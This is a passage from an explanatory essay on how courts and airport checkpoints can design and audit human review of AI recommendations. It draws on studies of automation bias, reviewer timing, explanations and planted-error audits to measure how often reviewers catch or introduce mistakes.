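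The losses came from tasks at which the AI was better than people. On those tasks, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. On tasks at which people were better, the combination did better than either alone. Researchers in one study found both patterns with an AI that was equally accurate in each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
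|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task also know better when to distrust it. An institution therefore needs to measure the performance of its reviewers and its AI separately before combining them. If the AI is clearly better, letting reviewers override it freely will probably make the results worse.

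Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35, a figure based on only 171 results. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers with little human checking, so some of the data may be wrong. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, so for courts its findings are more relevant to language models than to risk scores.

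People may also fail to improve on an AI because they have no information that it lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as new evidence even though both rely on much the same information. If the overlap is large enough, the pair in the model never does better than the better of the two working alone. A screener looks at the same image as the detector, whereas a judge who hears the defendant learns things that no one entered into the software.

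All these results concern measurable performance. A court may keep a judge for sentencing because someone must answer for the sentence. The results do not bear on that reason, but the court still has to decide how the judge should use the AI.

### Which cases reach a person

A reviewer who must decide every case has less time for each one as the volume grows. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, explores letting the AI decide some cases by itself. More generally, Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results in experiments that gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

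A judge should decide every case in which someone could lose their liberty, so a court cannot use AI to reduce the number of detention cases that judges see. It can automate other work, such as grouping similar hearings, and give judges the time saved. The court should be wary of sending judges only the cases the AI is unsure about, because nobody would then see the mistakes it makes with confidence.

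Checking a random sample of the remaining cases helps find common errors but not rare ones. Suppose a court automates 1,000 minor decisions a month and a judge rechecks 50 of them. Her sample has a 92 per cent chance of including an error that affects one case in 20, but only a 5 per cent chance of including one that affects a single case.

At a checkpoint, alarm-only viewing is a filter of this kind. An operator can use some of the time this saves to open more bags, which gives staff information the detector did not have.

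### Whether the person answers first

A reviewer can form her own view before she sees the AI output, or she can start from the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of making people think for themselves. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and correctly identified that ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

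Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Design | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Answer first, ask or wait | 27% | 57% |

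People made to think first caught many more of the AI's errors but were not significantly more accurate overall, so they must have lost some of the benefit of its correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people working without it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

The better people did with a design when the AI was wrong, the less they tended to trust and like it. A court that asks judges which screen they prefer may therefore choose one that helps them catch fewer errors. On one measure, only participants who enjoy demanding mental work clearly benefited, so the average gain may not apply to every reviewer.

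Showing the output late has other benefits. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint, reports that a number influenced people's estimates more when they saw it before the background information than after it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains that, in its own experiment, having people answer before they saw the AI's output made the AI's influence visible. If a judge writes "release" before seeing the score and then orders detention, the record shows that she changed her mind. If she saw the score first and agreed with it, nobody can tell whether it influenced her.

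However, a first answer can be wrong and hard to give up. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before they see any AI output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or entrench the accountant's own mistake.

For a judge, answering before she sees the AI output adds little work, because she should read the file anyway. She might worry that a losing party will use her first answer against her. But that party has a fair interest in knowing that the decision changed after she saw the output, so a court should decide in advance when to disclose the first answer.

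Requiring two answers for every bag would slow a checkpoint that allows 15 seconds per image. An airport could instead test a display that shows the plain image for a few seconds before the red frames appear. This delay would not help with explosives alarms if staff search every bag that sets one off.

### What the reviewer sees with the output

Showing reviewers the AI's reasons often just makes the AI more persuasive, rather than helping them spot bad reasons. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations made participants more accurate overall, but also more likely to follow the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

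Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the combined advice more often. But Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the AI to be right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Seeing the two conclusions conflict did not change people's decisions.

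A court could easily create the same false reassurance. If a risk score and an AI summary both suggest that a defendant is dangerous, they may both be based on the same old conviction. A screen that shows them as two independent sources in agreement would overstate the evidence.

The two meta-analyses seem to conflict on explanations. The 2024 one found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, while the 2026 one found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. The 2026 result doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. If an AI is usually right, explanations that make people follow it more often will raise their average accuracy even if they catch no more of its mistakes.

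The underlying evidence may be more useful than the AI's account of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the evidence tended to rely less on the AI, and those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. These links were fairly weak, and people who already distrusted the AI may have used the evidence more.

A court can link each sentence of an AI summary to a page of the file. The links would let a judge check what the AI included, but not what it left out. The court can also show the facts behind a score and the local outcomes for people who received that score. At a checkpoint, screeners can check the AI's result against the whole image, and use a trace test or a search if the image is inconclusive.

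### How much time to allow

Time pressure seems to make reviewers rely more on the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without an AI estimate. Their answers moved towards the AI's estimate, whether that made the answers better or worse, and this effect appeared stronger when they had to hurry.

But more time does not guarantee a better check. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Workers spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on correct ones. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that workers who took longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

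A court can work out how many files a judge can handle. A short file of 3,000 words takes about 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so the imagined magistrate with sixty such files needs 12 hours just to read them. Limiting the number of files is better than putting a timer on the approval button, since a judge can answer her email until the timer runs out. The limit causes delay, and defendants in custody bear much of it.

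The case for speed is stronger at checkpoints, because a few extra seconds per check quickly create queues. Slowing down may not help much either, since people forced to do so in earlier experiments still missed rare targets. An airport would probably gain more by using the time for searches.

### Whether a second person checks

A second reviewer helps only if she can disagree for reasons of her own. If both reviewers see the same AI output before they answer, it may mislead them both. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can then make their work look better than it is.

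A second AI is not an easy substitute. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the first AI even when it was right. People became more suspicious in general but no better at telling which advice was wrong.

Courts can justify a second judge for decisions that are hard to undo, such as keeping someone in custody, if she reads the file before seeing the AI's score or her colleague's answer. But this doubles the judicial time, and each judge may become careless because she expects the other to catch mistakes. The court also needs a rule for disagreements, such as holding a prompt hearing with lawyers.

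At a checkpoint, opening the bag usually tells staff more than a second look at the same image.

### What disagreement costs the reviewer

Institutions often make it easier to accept an AI output than to reject it. In the emissions experiment, some workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures.

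Workers who had to correct the figures they rejected were 68 per cent accurate, slightly better than the 66 per cent for workers who could reject a figure without correcting it, but the difference disappeared in the fuller analysis. In this experiment the extra work mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another, so whether it does harm depends on which mistake is worse. Beck and colleagues present it mainly as a danger.

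If a bail judge must write reasons only when she rejects an AI's recommendation to detain, she has an incentive to detain. The court could remove that incentive by requiring reasons for every detention, whatever the AI recommended. Some of those reasons would be formulaic, but agreeing with the AI would no longer save the judge work.

A screener who disagrees with the detector faces different consequences. If she sends a bag to be searched after the detector reports no threat, the queue grows and her colleagues may blame her. A manager who ranks screeners by speed adds to the pressure. The operator can make "search" as easy to click as "clear" and look into a screener's needless searches only if they are far more frequent than her colleagues'. It would have to accept more searches as a result.

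Bonuses may not help much. Beck and colleagues offered some workers extra pay for finishing in the most accurate 10 per cent and found no consistent effect. Workers sceptical of AI missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. A court can hardly choose judges by their opinion of AI, and an airport would learn more from testing screeners than from asking their views.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

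A reviewer with little control over a system may still take the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. But while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, blaming the nearest operator of an automated system protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water. The control room had no direct display of the relevant water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also left a recurring fault unrepaired. Early news coverage nevertheless blamed human error.

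Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, but argues that years of highly automated flying had prepared them badly for a sudden emergency. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot met that standard, so any failure could only be attributed to the pilots.

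Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced them to the manufacturer. Institutions therefore have good reason to investigate the whole system before naming an individual.

The principal at Kenwood High School was in a similar position to the operators at Three Mile Island, because the district had sent her an alert that made its cancellation easy to miss.

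Even if Elish is right, some reviewers deserve blame, such as a judge who has time to read a file but signs without opening it. An institution can ask whether another competent person would probably have made the same mistake under the same conditions. If so, replacing the reviewer will not prevent the mistake from happening again.

An institution can name the manager who sets reviewers' workload and hold that person responsible for it. It can also test the reviewer and the system together before approving either, and protect the jobs of reviewers who refuse a batch they cannot check properly. A judge would still answer for her ruling, but the court's managers should have to explain why they gave her sixty files. These changes would partly address Green's objection that oversight rules shift blame to front-line officials.

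### An audit in which the override rate reveals nothing

Suppose an AI makes 2,000 recommendations, each with two possible answers, such as "release" or "detain", and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers override 80 of the 2,000. Forty of these overrides correct an error, and the other 40 replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted | 1,860 correct decisions | 60 missed errors |
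| Reviewer overrode | 40 spoiled decisions | 40 fixed errors |

The AI's recommendations were right in 1,900 cases, and so were the final decisions, so accuracy is 95 per cent with or without the reviewers. Their override rate of 4 per cent doesn't show whether they helped. At the same rate, they could have raised accuracy to 98 per cent by fixing 70 errors and spoiling 10 correct recommendations, or lowered it to 92 per cent by fixing 10 and spoiling 70.

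An audit should therefore report the *catch rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers fix, and the *spoil rate*, the share of correct ones that they change. Here the catch rate is 40 per cent and the spoil rate 2.1 per cent. The reviewers have some skill, since 80 overrides chosen at random would have fixed only four errors. But correct recommendations are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the reviewers introduce about as many errors as they fix. *Why not both?* (2023) also questions using agreement rates to measure trust, because these rates also depend on how confident people are in themselves.

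Overrides can leave overall accuracy unchanged but change who is harmed by the errors. If reviewers changed 80 of the AI's recommendations from "release" to "detain" and half of those changes were right, they prevented 40 mistaken releases and caused 40 mistaken detentions. An auditor should report mistaken releases and mistaken detentions separately, and the court should decide how to weigh them.

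Suppose a second reviewer has the same catch and spoil rates as the first, and the two make mistakes independently. If either reviewer can override the AI alone, together they fix 64 errors but spoil about 79 correct recommendations, which leaves 115 wrong decisions. If both must agree to an override, they fix only 16 errors but spoil about one correct recommendation, which leaves 85 wrong decisions.

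Requiring two people to agree on an override therefore gives higher overall accuracy here, and the second person reviews only 80 cases. But it leaves 84 of the AI's errors uncorrected. If those errors put people in jail, a court might reasonably prefer the rule with lower overall accuracy.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

In practice, an auditor does not know which 100 recommendations are wrong. An auditor who rechecked the 80 overrides would find that half were mistaken, but would find none of the errors that reviewers missed, because those are among the 1,920 accepted recommendations. A random sample of 200 accepted recommendations would contain only about six missed errors, and from those the auditor could conclude only that reviewers had missed between about 25 and 125 in total.

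Planting errors solves this problem, because the auditor knows where they are. Airports already do this when they insert images of weapons into scans. A police force could add pairs of lookalikes to the face matches that its reviewers check, and a school district could send its reviewers a harmless image marked as showing a gun. Only the reviewers must receive these test alerts, because a fake alert that reached other staff could bring armed officers to a school.

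Suppose reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors. The margin of error is about twice the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 10 percentage points, so their true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. Halving the margin requires four times as many planted errors. If one reviewer gets only ten planted errors and catches five, the margin is about 30 points, far too wide to rank her against a colleague.

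The result also depends on which errors the auditor plants. In the emissions experiment, workers corrected 82 per cent of simple slips such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for a valid figure. A court that plants misspelt names might find a reassuring catch rate even if its judges would miss an omitted medical report. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes.

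Planted errors cannot measure the spoil rate, so the test also needs correct recommendations with known answers. People look harder when errors are common, so planting 100 extra errors among 2,000 cases may raise the catch rate above its normal level. If an institution stops planting errors after a good result, its reviewers may no longer take the extra care that helped produce that result.

### What courts can test instead

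Planting errors in live court cases would show how judges perform when they do not know which case is a test. But a judge who misses an invented conviction in a bail summary may jail someone because of it. The court could build a safeguard to stop such orders before they take effect. But if judges missed 50 planted errors and the safeguard had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each resulting order, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one got through.

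No court should accept that risk for the sake of an audit. A defendant has not agreed to take part, and if a court puts false facts in her file, she has good reason to distrust the rest of it. A ministry that chose which judges to mislead would also threaten judicial independence. A court could more easily defend planting a false citation in a research memo that staff must verify before any judge sees it.

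Testing judges on closed cases is safer. Auditors can take files from cases whose appeal deadline has passed, remove the names and add an AI summary with a known error, such as the missing doctor's letter in the asylum example. Judges then review the files in no more than their usual time. They will probably be more careful than normal because they know it is a test. If they still catch only half of the errors, the court has little reason to expect them to do better in live work.

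The court can use the same files to compare designs. It could randomly assign half of the judges to answer before they see the summary and the other half to see the summary first, then compare the two groups' catch and spoil rates.

Tests using closed cases work best for errors of fact or law. For discretionary decisions, a court can use blind second opinions, in which another judge decides a random sample of current cases without seeing the AI output or the first decision. Suppose judges who saw the AI's recommendation followed it in 95 per cent of these cases, and the blind judges reached the same result as the AI in 80 per cent. The difference suggests that the recommendation changed about 15 per cent of decisions, though with a sample of 100 cases this estimate could be off by about nine percentage points.

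That comparison would measure how much the AI influences the court's rulings, much as the pretrial experiments did by withholding the score at random, though it would not show which judge was right. The court also has to decide beforehand what to do if a blind judge would have released someone who is now in custody. It should offer that person a prompt new hearing, not just file the result as research data.

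### Records to keep and signs of a failing check

Auditors can reconstruct a review only if the institution recorded it at the time. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted social science, places human checks before the results are visible. It did not observe how long the reviewers spent, what information they considered or how much they would have disagreed with one another. A court or checkpoint needs that information to find out why a check works or fails, so it should keep:

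- the AI output exactly as the reviewer saw it, and the version of the system
- the documents or images she opened, and when
- her own first answer and how sure she was, if the design asks for them
- the final decision, the reasons for it and the time of approval
- the name of any second reviewer, and what that person had already seen
- what happened later, such as the result of a search or an appeal

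Detailed logs of a judge's work could also be used to put pressure on her. The judiciary, not a ministry, should hold them and should use totals to manage workloads. It should set clear rules for opening an individual record in an appeal or a complaint.

Several patterns in these records are warning signs, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
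|---|---|---|
| Approval takes less time than reading the file | The reviewer read it earlier | When she opened the documents |
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The AI is nearly always right | Their catch rate on known errors |
| Reasons repeat the AI's wording | The draft was accurate | Whether they mention anything in the file that the draft left out |
| All overrides go in one direction | The AI tends to err that way | Blind second opinions on cases of both kinds |
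| Overrides become rarer each month | The supplier improved the system | A new test on the current version |

Faster work alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Workers in the emissions experiment averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, but they may have sped up because they had learned the task. But a judge who approves a 3,000-word file 40 seconds after first opening it cannot have read it.

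If the records show that reviewers approved cases without reading them, the institution should stop using the AI for those decisions until it has fixed the check. It should also have someone review the affected cases from scratch, starting with those of people still in custody.
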